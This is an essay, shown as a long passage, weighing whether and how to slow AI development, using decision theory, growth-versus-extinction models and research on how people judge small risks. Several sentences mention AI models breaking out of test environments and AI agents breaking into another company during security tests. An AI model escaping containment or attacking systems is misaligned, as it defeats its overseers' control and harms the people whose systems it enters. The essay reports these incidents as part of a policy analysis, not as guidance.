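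Weitzman avoids the conclusion that we should spend everything by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, which makes the total finite. He sets the limit with a number similar to the value of a statistical life. But the answer depends heavily on that number, which we cannot determine from past experience. In one example where survival is valued very highly, avoiding a roughly 0.5 percent chance that all life ends is worth about 83 percent of consumption.

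The economist William Nordhaus replies that the theorem holds only when fat tails are combined with strong aversion to risk. If the tail is thin, or if an extra dollar has only limited value to people facing ruin, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. The assumption about ruin is hard to believe, since it implies that people would pay almost any sum to remove a tiny chance of losing everything. People regularly accept small risks of death for minor benefits, for example by crossing a road to buy coffee. A fat tail is also not evidence that any particular measure would make it thinner.

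Weitzman named "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers that might be comparable with climate change, but his intuition was that climate change was the most critical. He compared the dangers by how far existing knowledge limits the probability of extreme outcomes. The record of past impacts limits it for asteroids, but nobody has seen the planet respond to a release of greenhouse gases as fast as the current one. AI looks more like climate change in this respect, and is arguably worse, because climate scientists can at least base their estimates on physics.

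The infinite result does not carry over to AI if we count only people now alive, since that limits the possible loss. The warning about method still applies, because an economist who models only the most likely effects of AI, such as faster growth and lost jobs, may leave out the largest part of the expected loss.

### Keeping options open

A country that delays a technology by a year can still build it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) treats taking precautions against irreversible harm as buying an option, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later.

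The payoffs in the table show what such an option is worth. At a 10 percent chance of danger, doing nothing has an expected value of 44. If a delay would reveal whether AI is dangerous, the government could ban dangerous AI and allow safe AI, which would raise the expected value to 0.9 × 60 = 54. The delay is therefore worth up to 10. It is worth at most 5 if tests during the delay would detect danger only half the time, and nothing if nobody would learn anything.

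This reasoning still works fairly well when the probability is unknown. A delay that meant a loss of 1 but revealed the truth would be worthwhile at any probability of danger between about 1 and 98 percent. Real tests reveal much less, so the range would be narrower. Even so, supporters of a short delay don't need a precise forecast, as long as they can say what people would learn during it.

Opponents of an AI law can ask to delay the law until more is known, and its supporters can ask to delay the technology for the same reason. US government guidance in force until 2023 suggested that officials consider deferring a rule while they gather data, but warned that deferral has costs too. The case for keeping options open favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo. Legislators can usually repeal an audit requirement. But once developers publish a model's code and weights, the numbers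 that determine how it behaves, they cannot fix the published copies when someone finds a flaw, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

Precautions can be hard to undo as well. Weitzman observed that emitting greenhouse gases might prove a hugely expensive, irreversible mistake, but so might massive investment in clean energy that turns out to be partly unnecessary. Delaying AI is also irreversible for anyone who dies waiting for a treatment that AI would have produced.

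### Bengio and the case for resilience

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gives the best-known precautionary argument about AI. He says that nobody knows how to make sure an AI smarter than people would behave as intended, and that the possible losses include extinction. He therefore wants very strong evidence from anyone who says there is nothing to worry about. To those who fear losing the benefits, he answers that it may be better to control the risks first and find the cure for cancer a bit later.

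Bengio also claims that rational decision-making under such uncertainty "leads to the precautionary principle". Standard decision theory does not lead there by itself, because it weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Bengio himself uses a probability to answer the comparison with Pascal's wager. He cites the median of 5 percent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although he says elsewhere that such figures are not enough to drive policy on their own. His argument is closer to the philosopher Huw Price's rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This rule is sounder than maximin because it takes probability into account. But a danger that we cannot ignore may justify research and inspections without justifying a halt.

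Tokson goes further and recommends maximin for AI. He argues that regulating to reduce a meaningful catastrophic risk is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. But he concedes that regulation might be unjustified if its benefits were smaller than those of the innovation it prevented. A strict follower of maximin would not make that comparison, so his position seems more moderate.

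The opposing view is that society should respond to uncertain dangers by building resilience and gathering evidence. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, want institutions that reduce present harms and can respond to new dangers as people learn about them. They would focus on what researchers can study now, such as existing systems and their immediate successors. They argue that people misusing AI is a more likely and more immediate danger than AI acting on its own, and that rules written for the more distant danger could entrench the companies that propose them.

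Measures that build resilience or gather evidence are attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities. Better computer security and early detection of new viruses are useful whether or not an attacker has AI. But resilience depends on surviving the first failure, so people can learn from a break-in at a software company but not from an extinction. Gathering evidence may also require some restriction, since inspectors cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company lets them or the law requires it to.

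The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Lazar and colleagues endorse the precautionary principle and concrete steps against dangers that have not yet appeared, and Bengio wants much more research to understand and quantify the risk. They disagree mainly about how urgent the extreme dangers are. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues assumed that most people who warned of extinction thought runaway AI was still some way off. Some who now give warnings, such as Hubinger and Williams, talk about timescales of ten years or three years.

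### Is not building AI just as dangerous?

Baum (2014) uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the choice between using a technology that could fail catastrophically and living with the problems it might have solved. Sunstein says regulators should consider possible miracles as well as worst cases. Some people conclude that the risks of developing advanced AI and of going without it cancel out, because a world without it might be destroyed by something it could have prevented.

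Ord's estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The 5 percent that Shulman and Thornley used is for a full-scale nuclear war, which need not end humanity's future. Together, Ord's two estimates come to about 3 percent a century, or 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if advanced AI removed both dangers as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would add only about 0.03 points of risk, and would break even if it reduced the risk from AI by the same amount. That is about a three-hundredth of Ord's 10 percent for AI, and about a twelfth of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction. In practice, AI would not remove these dangers at once, and it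 might make engineered pandemics more likely.

The claim that the dangers cancel out is therefore weak against a short, productive delay, unless the risk from AI is very low. It has more force against a permanent ban. Over a century, the dangers that AI might have removed add up to about 3 percentage points of risk. That is well below Ord's figure for AI, but it matches the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 and is about eight times the superforecasters' median. The assumption that AI would remove these dangers is no better supported than the forecasts of disaster. But supporters of a permanent ban who say that nobody can estimate the danger of AI cannot also be sure that it is greater than the dangers AI might prevent.

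## What slowing AI would cost

Premise 3 is that available measures would lower the probability of catastrophe without causing unacceptable losses. For restrictions on AI, most of the loss is benefits people would go without, and its size varies greatly between measures. The table lists six measures, roughly from the smallest loss to the largest.

| Measure | What it might prevent | What it gives up |
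|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and outside audits | Repeats of failures that a company would rather keep quiet | Staff time and some commercial secrecy |
| Testing before release | Public access to a model that helps people make weapons or attack networks | Usually some weeks |
| Government power to block a model | Release or use of a model that fails its tests | The benefits of any safe model that officials block by mistake |
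| Mandatory waiting periods | AI improving AI faster than people can examine it | Some months of AI's help with each new generation of models |
| A pause of several years | Superintelligence arriving before anyone can control it | Years of growth and medical progress |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Every catastrophe that requires superintelligence | Everything superintelligence could bring |

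The order can change in practice, since a blocking power that an agency never uses costs less than an audit that takes months.

Audits need not delay AI development, but without them a government has to take a company's word for how safe its models are. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could see offices, systems and internal risk assessments and publish most of what they found. Anthropic has committed to this.

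Testing before release can keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it comes too late for harm that starts inside the company. Several of this summer's break-ins happened during security tests, so there is reason to assess models when training or internal use begins. Tests are also more useful if someone can act on the results. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei had already asked for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Officials with the power to block a model may use it too often, because the damage from a dangerous model they let through would be easier to identify than the patients a blocked one would have saved.

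A pause is a much larger step. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but hopes the world would be ready by then. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, the best-known supporters of a ban, propose a treaty with no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would also leave today's models in use, so any help they can give someone who wants to make a virus would remain available.

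### Growth against extinction

The main argument against the last two measures is that the benefits of AI would be worth some risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year that it runs. Society should keep running it as long as

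*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. With Jones's numbers, society should continue until *v* reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because another dollar then matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

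The result depends on how fast *v* rises. Suppose that doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. Then *v* reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the total chance of extinction to one in three. If doubling consumption instead cuts that value to a quarter, *v* reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57 percent. Society then switches the AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should switch the AI off at once in both cases. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to show how the trade-off works.

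In a second model, the danger comes all at once when people first use AI, which may also lengthen lives. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking if AI raised annual growth from 2 to 10 percent.

| Value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | AI brings growth only | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to about a half | 35% | 57% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
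| Falls to an eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the assumption in the first row unappealing, because it makes almost any risk short of certain death worth taking for unlimited wealth. In the second row, even unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, since very rich people gain little from more money. Longer life doesn't lose its value this way, so halving death rates raises the acceptable risk much more.

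On the second row's assumptions, growth alone would justify accepting the AI experts' median risk of 3 percent, but not the 10 percent that researchers gave in 2024. If AI also halved death rates, both risks would be acceptable. This result counts against a permanent ban, because the model compares using AI with never using it, but it counts much less against a pause. Jones says that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his limits apply once it can't fall any further.

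### Bostrom and the interests of the living

Bostrom takes the medical argument much further. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because people who refuse to play that game stay alive. Superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He considers only the interests of people now alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if

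(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk up to 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits also compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait if waiting makes the technology safer. In his basic model the best delay, in years, is

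*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. If the result is negative, people should launch at once. A 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of eight months, and a 50 percent risk justifies about nine years. A 5 percent risk that falls at the same rate justifies no wait at all. Valuing future years less, by 3 percent a year, lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years.

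One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years, when most people now alive are still fairly young. This matters for the risks that experts name. If the risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula, but waiting about four years is best with the real death rate.

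The real death rate also shows roughly how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile for people now alive. The next table counts every death equally and assumes that each year of delay postpones superintelligence by a year.

| Delay | Deaths from all causes meanwhile | Risk reduction needed if superintelligence would prevent all of them | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points | 0.009 points |
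| 90 days | 15 million | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| Ten years | 620 million | 8 points | 0.8 points |

If superintelligence quickly put an end to ordinary death, a ten-year pause would therefore need to remove most of a 10 percent risk to make up for the deaths during the delay. Removing all of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the AI experts' 3 percent would not be enough. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the pause would have to remove about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. This smaller benefit seems more realistic for the first decade, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach patients all over the world. Bostrom makes this point about the medicine that AI just short of superintelligence might produce.

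Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. This is risky because a superintelligence would already exist while they studied it. Models have broken out of their test environments this summer, and a more capable one might do so irreversibly. Tests might not give enough warning either. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test 20 percent of the time, so it would pass three independent tests in a row about half the time.

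### Future people and consent

Someone who also cares about all later generations will see much less harm in waiting. Ordinary deaths during a delay do not end humanity, so the main harm is the chance that some other catastrophe does. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk when AI risk is high compared with the other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is low. Ord's estimates put the risks from engineered pandemics and nuclear war at about 0.03 percentage points a year, a small fraction of the 0.8 points in the table. Bostrom leaves the concern for later generations to future work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

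Jones finds that even someone who counts future people equally might accept a 50 percent risk of extinction if AI would double every lifespan, because future people would live longer too. But this is again a choice between AI now and no AI ever. A ten-year delay would only postpone the longer lifespans by ten years, a much smaller loss to future people than extinction.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they agree to an AI launch, and they would probably give different answers. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have more to lose. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has more to gain from rushing than most people, still writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for it abhorrent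 in present circumstances.

Someone who favors speed can reply that dying patients have not consented to a delay either. That is true, but governments usually require stronger reasons to expose healthy people to a new lethal danger than to withhold an untested cure. The lack of consent suggests that a few companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence, though it does not show that nobody should ever build it. No existing government can consent for the whole world either.

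### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause. In his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI's benefits could include curing most major diseases within five to ten years.

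Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January, and says it will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough. The headline of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) wrongly says the company has halted the model. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

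The essay's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, which a qualified agency could extend. An agency would also set the capability thresholds for blocking models whose safeguards lag behind. Amodei proposes no figures for these thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

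By the figures in the table, delaying superintelligence by six weeks would be worthwhile if it cut risk by 0.09 percentage points, even on the most hopeful view of what AI could do for medicine. Because rivals would carry on, a delay at one company would hold back medical progress less, but it would also reduce risk less.

Häggström (2026) criticizes the plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, doubts that outsiders can check the delay, since only Anthropic's own documents record the original date. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors.

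The most serious objection, from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that the right choices can make the risks very small. A few months for each model may be all that companies need if careful work is enough to make AI safe, but if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, 90 days is unlikely to be enough time to find out. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so a lot depends on what evidence would convince him.

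### The race with China

Amodei worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which limits how long a delay he can accept. According to WPXI, he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If a 90-day wait for each generation of models set American companies back by the full 90 days, and China did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

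The objection is therefore weak against short delays but strong against a long pause in one country. Amodei would protect the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips and to foreign data centres. This could make short delays less risky, but a one-year lead would still be too short for a ten-year pause.

A long pause needs an agreement. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Either side might cheat in secret, or accuse the other of cheating. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. These are reasons to start with short agreements that governments can check. The race argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, and who wins matters much less if it can't.

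### Power for officials and for large companies

In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Bostrom has similar fears about long pauses. A government moratorium with an exception for national security could push AI into military hands, where the public would see less of it. A worldwide ban would need strong enforcement, which might become a tool of dictatorship.

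But without rules, a few companies would hold that power, and their executives don't answer to voters. Lawmakers can limit the power they give officials by requiring them to publish their reasons, allowing court appeals, and making the power expire unless the legislature renews it. Such limits suit a power to block particular models quite well, but suit a permanent worldwide ban much less well, since it would have to keep working in every country for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence.

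Le Pogam also thinks the rules would protect the largest companies, which would help write them and can afford many lawyers. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, made the charge more harshly, accusing an Anthropic co-founder of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025) replies in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders seem to believe what they say. He may be right, but sincere people can still propose rules that keep competitors out.

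Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers the objection for most start-ups but not for one about to reach the frontier. A hypothetical $10 million audit would matter little to a company that has just raised $81 billion, but it could matter to a new rival. Waiting periods give rivals time to catch up with the leader, but the same rule may stop them from overtaking it. The greatest danger to competition is probably that established companies could try to have capability thresholds set to suit their own models. An agency would need its own experts to set the thresholds independently, and many of the people with the right experience work for those companies.

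## How people judge small chances of disaster

In an expected-loss calculation, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is ten times as bad as a 1 percent chance. Few people react to risk that way. This matters for premise 4, that political pressure makes protective measures more likely, because the pressure has to come from citizens judging a danger nobody has experienced. Most of the research on how they might judge it concerns floods, cancer and electric shocks.

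### Counting a small chance as zero, or as too much

Howard Kunreuther spent much of his career studying why people fail to insure against natural disasters. One reason is that they treat a small probability as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), which he co-wrote, describes laboratory experiments in which many participants bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. Companies can make the same mistake. Before gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical firms thought such an accident was too unlikely to need attention.

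*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a threshold of probability below which people pay little or nothing for insurance and above which they pay much more than the expected loss. Stating a risk in a small unit, such as per trip, can push it below the threshold. When researchers put the chance of dying in a car accident at 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt.

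Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes the overweighting. It replaces each probability with a weight that also depends on how people perceive that probability, as *Rediscovering Risk* explains. A standard formula for the weight is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. At that value, people give a 1 percent chance of a loss a weight of about 4 percent and a 10 percent chance about 17 percent, so a tenfold rise in probability raises the weight only about fourfold. The estimate comes from choices about money with exact odds. It is a poor guide to probabilities far below 1 percent, where some people see no risk and others overreact.

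People also find it hard to tell one small probability from another. Kunreuther and his co-authors found that people would on average pay the same for insurance against a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of these figures and so couldn't compare them. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman conclude that people need fairly detailed comparisons, such as with car accidents, before they can judge how safe a chemical plant is. Seeing two figures together doesn't always help. In a study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20 percent more for a risk reduction three times as large.

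The one exception to this indifference is when a risk can be eliminated. People will pay much more to lower a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3, though both prevent the same expected number of deaths. This probably helps campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, who can say a ban would remove a danger, while supporters of audits can only promise to reduce it.

### What fear does to the numbers

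Strong feeling seems to make people even less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked participants what they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. For other participants, the risk was a $20 penalty. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For the shock, the median was $7 at 1 percent and only $10 at 99 percent.

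Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He argues that when an outcome is frightening, people react to how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is. A less dramatic explanation is that people can multiply a $20 penalty by its probability but have no such number for a shock. *Money does not stink* describes an experiment that addresses part of this problem. Participants faced real losses of money and real unpleasant smells, and the researchers matched each loss to the amount that participant would pay to avoid the smell. People were still less sensitive to probability with smells than with money.

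Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold higher risk raised the average payment by 173 percent among students who had not read the description and by 81 percent among those who had. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase among those who read the description, but the difference was not statistically significant.

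A large replication project, *Many labs 2* (2018), adds to the doubt. It repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants, and 54 percent held up. Rottenstreich and Hsee's claim that emotionally attractive outcomes gain appeal when they are uncertain did not. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the new result was tiny and in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment, so it doesn't refute that result, but a single experiment with imaginary shocks is weak evidence for a theory of public panic. The evidence that people respond too little to differences in probability is much stronger than the evidence that fear makes this worse.

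Feelings also affect how people judge a technology's benefits. Two studies in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* confirmed an older finding that people who think a technology is riskier also think it is less useful, although a technology can be both very dangerous and very useful. Someone frightened of AI may therefore think society would lose little by banning it, while an enthusiast may think the dangers are small.

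### When the number of victims stops mattering

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish two ways of valuing things that would explain this. When people calculate, they give each additional victim roughly the same weight, but when they go by feeling, they respond to the fact that someone is suffering and respond little more when the number rises.

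Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they surveyed 1,000 Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked how likely the death of everyone on Earth would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 20 percent, which amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths. Half the participants first answered the same question about a city of a million people, and their median for the whole world was 9.5 percent. People apparently took more account of the size of the loss when they had a smaller one to compare it with.

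In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people also count the loss of later generations. They asked participants to rank three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 percent of the world's population, or everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from nobody to 80 percent or from 80 percent to everyone. The second step involves far fewer deaths, so anyone who chose it sees extinction as uniquely bad. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who devised the test, chose the second step but expected most people to disagree.

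He was right about most people. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked the question in different ways.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
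| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity has a long and wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. People have less immediate suffering to consider when the victims are zebras or when humans become sterile, so the loss of the species stands out more, although the effect of sterility was not quite statistically significant in the American sample. The reminder about long-term consequences may have worked partly because participants could guess from it which answer the researchers wanted. The largest effect came from promising participants a future without war, crime or sadness, which nobody can promise in a real debate.

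When the same researchers asked the plain question of people who regard reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad. Campaigners who share that view may not notice that their audience doesn't, and that an argument about the deaths of people now alive would persuade that audience more easily.

### Worried, but about other things first

Neither study asked about AI alone. Coleman and colleagues mentioned it in some questions as one possible cause of extinction, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. They collected responses between July 2022 and March 2024. The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent for this century. Americans said the chance would have to reach 30 percent for prevention to be the highest priority, and Chinese participants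 said 40 percent.

These answers are not very stable. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of American respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Yet 71 percent of the same sample gave a probability below the threshold they had set for making it the highest priority, so at least a third of the sample contradicted themselves. When another group of respondents ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

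Teaching people the argument from expected loss did not change their priorities. One group took a 10-to-15-minute course, with exercises, on multiplying probabilities by consequences, and was told to use the method. This group gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did, and its median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the untrained group. The comparison with a city also left priorities unchanged, although it had halved the threshold. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. People may also doubt that governments know what to do, or care more about suffering they can see now. If so, repeating the argument from expected loss is unlikely to persuade many voters.

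### Dangers without a precedent

A town can learn from a flood and build a wall, but some catastrophes are so rare that nobody can learn from them. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the mismanagement of these catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons." In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), he argues that this inability to learn is a better reason for acting in advance than uncertainty is. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such dangers, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar ones.

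The 5 percent median fits the second claim poorly, since a group of experts on extinction risks gave a median of 6 percent for this century from all causes. But when an earlier study asked people when humanity would die out, only 3 percent expected it within 100 years. The public may therefore have no firm estimate, and its low ranking of extinction is probably better evidence of how much people worry about it.

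Experience strongly affects how much people worry about a risk, even when the risk itself hasn't changed. According to Sunstein, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. This suggests that the public will be indifferent to AI risk for a long time and then suddenly alarmed after a vivid event. The event might not have to kill many people, as long as others could easily picture themselves among the victims. This summer's break-ins are a weak test of this pattern because they hit computer systems rather than people. If alarm comes, lawmakers may have only a short time to act on it, and a bill drafted calmly beforehand would probably be better than one written during the alarm.

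People would probably be about as alarmed by a quoted risk of 1 percent as by one of 10 percent, though the difference matters a lot in deciding whether a costly measure is worthwhile. Disagreement among experts might not calm people either. When Kip Viscusi gave people a high and a low estimate of the same risk, one from government and one from industry, they put more weight on the high one, whichever source it came from.

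### From personal risks to collective ones

Most of these experiments concern what people would pay to protect themselves. Voters have even less reason than insurance buyers to consider the odds, because they are not charged for supporting a pause in AI development and one vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to spend money and waiting time on small improvements in airline safety, presumably because they would have to do so more often. Support for slowing AI might likewise fall among people who expected to lose a job or a medical treatment because of the slowdown.

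Among risks that people face collectively, terrorism is the closest comparison to an AI disaster. Sunstein argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that people fear terrorism more than statistically larger risks, and that the law often responds to this fear. But he was writing after terrorist attacks had occurred, so his argument is a better guide to politics after an AI disaster than before one.

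The experiments also gave people probabilities to take as fact, but no one can give such probabilities for an AI catastrophe. A citizen who reacts the same way to a 1 percent risk and a 10 percent risk may be neglecting probability, or may have noticed that neither figure is reliable.

### Should public feeling count?

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concludes that sensible policy follows statistical evidence rather than the judgments of ordinary people, who make many mistakes about risk. One person can reasonably ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, the expected toll is 400 deaths, and a regulator should care. Following the statistics is a good rule for arsenic but is less helpful for AI catastrophe, because there are no statistics on it.

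Slovic defends the public's judgments of risk on the grounds that ordinary people care about things a death count leaves out, such as whether those at risk chose it, whether they can control it and whether it is shared fairly. By these standards, the public has grounds to object to AI even if the probability of disaster is low, because nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. Sunstein accepts that some of these concerns are legitimate but thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public.

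Strong feeling can therefore be a reason to give people a say in how companies build AI, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The chemical industry was confident before the Bhopal disaster, so calm is not evidence of safety either. Sunstein adds that fear is itself a harm, so a government may be justified in relieving it if the relief is worth the cost. Relieving fear could justify an inexpensive measure such as publishing test results, but it is a poor reason for an expensive one, because a measure can relieve fear without reducing the danger.

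## How the warning is worded and what the wording does

Each of the usual ways of warning the public about catastrophic AI risk leaves out something a listener would need to judge the warning.

| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | "There is a 10 percent chance" | What would happen, by when, and what people do in the meantime |
| Comparison | AI is like nuclear war, or Russian roulette | How the two dangers differ, and often how likely either is |
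| Story | A month-by-month account of an AI takeover | The chance that every step happens |
| Insider's testimony | A researcher resigns and speaks out | Evidence that outsiders can check, and the views of colleagues who stayed |
| Demonstrated incident | AI agents break into another company | How far the incident is from a catastrophe |

The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and wants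 more research could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90 percent and wants a ban.

Lazar and colleagues objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the executives who signed really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. The challenge to the executives is fair, but a danger can be urgent before it is close if preparing for it takes years.

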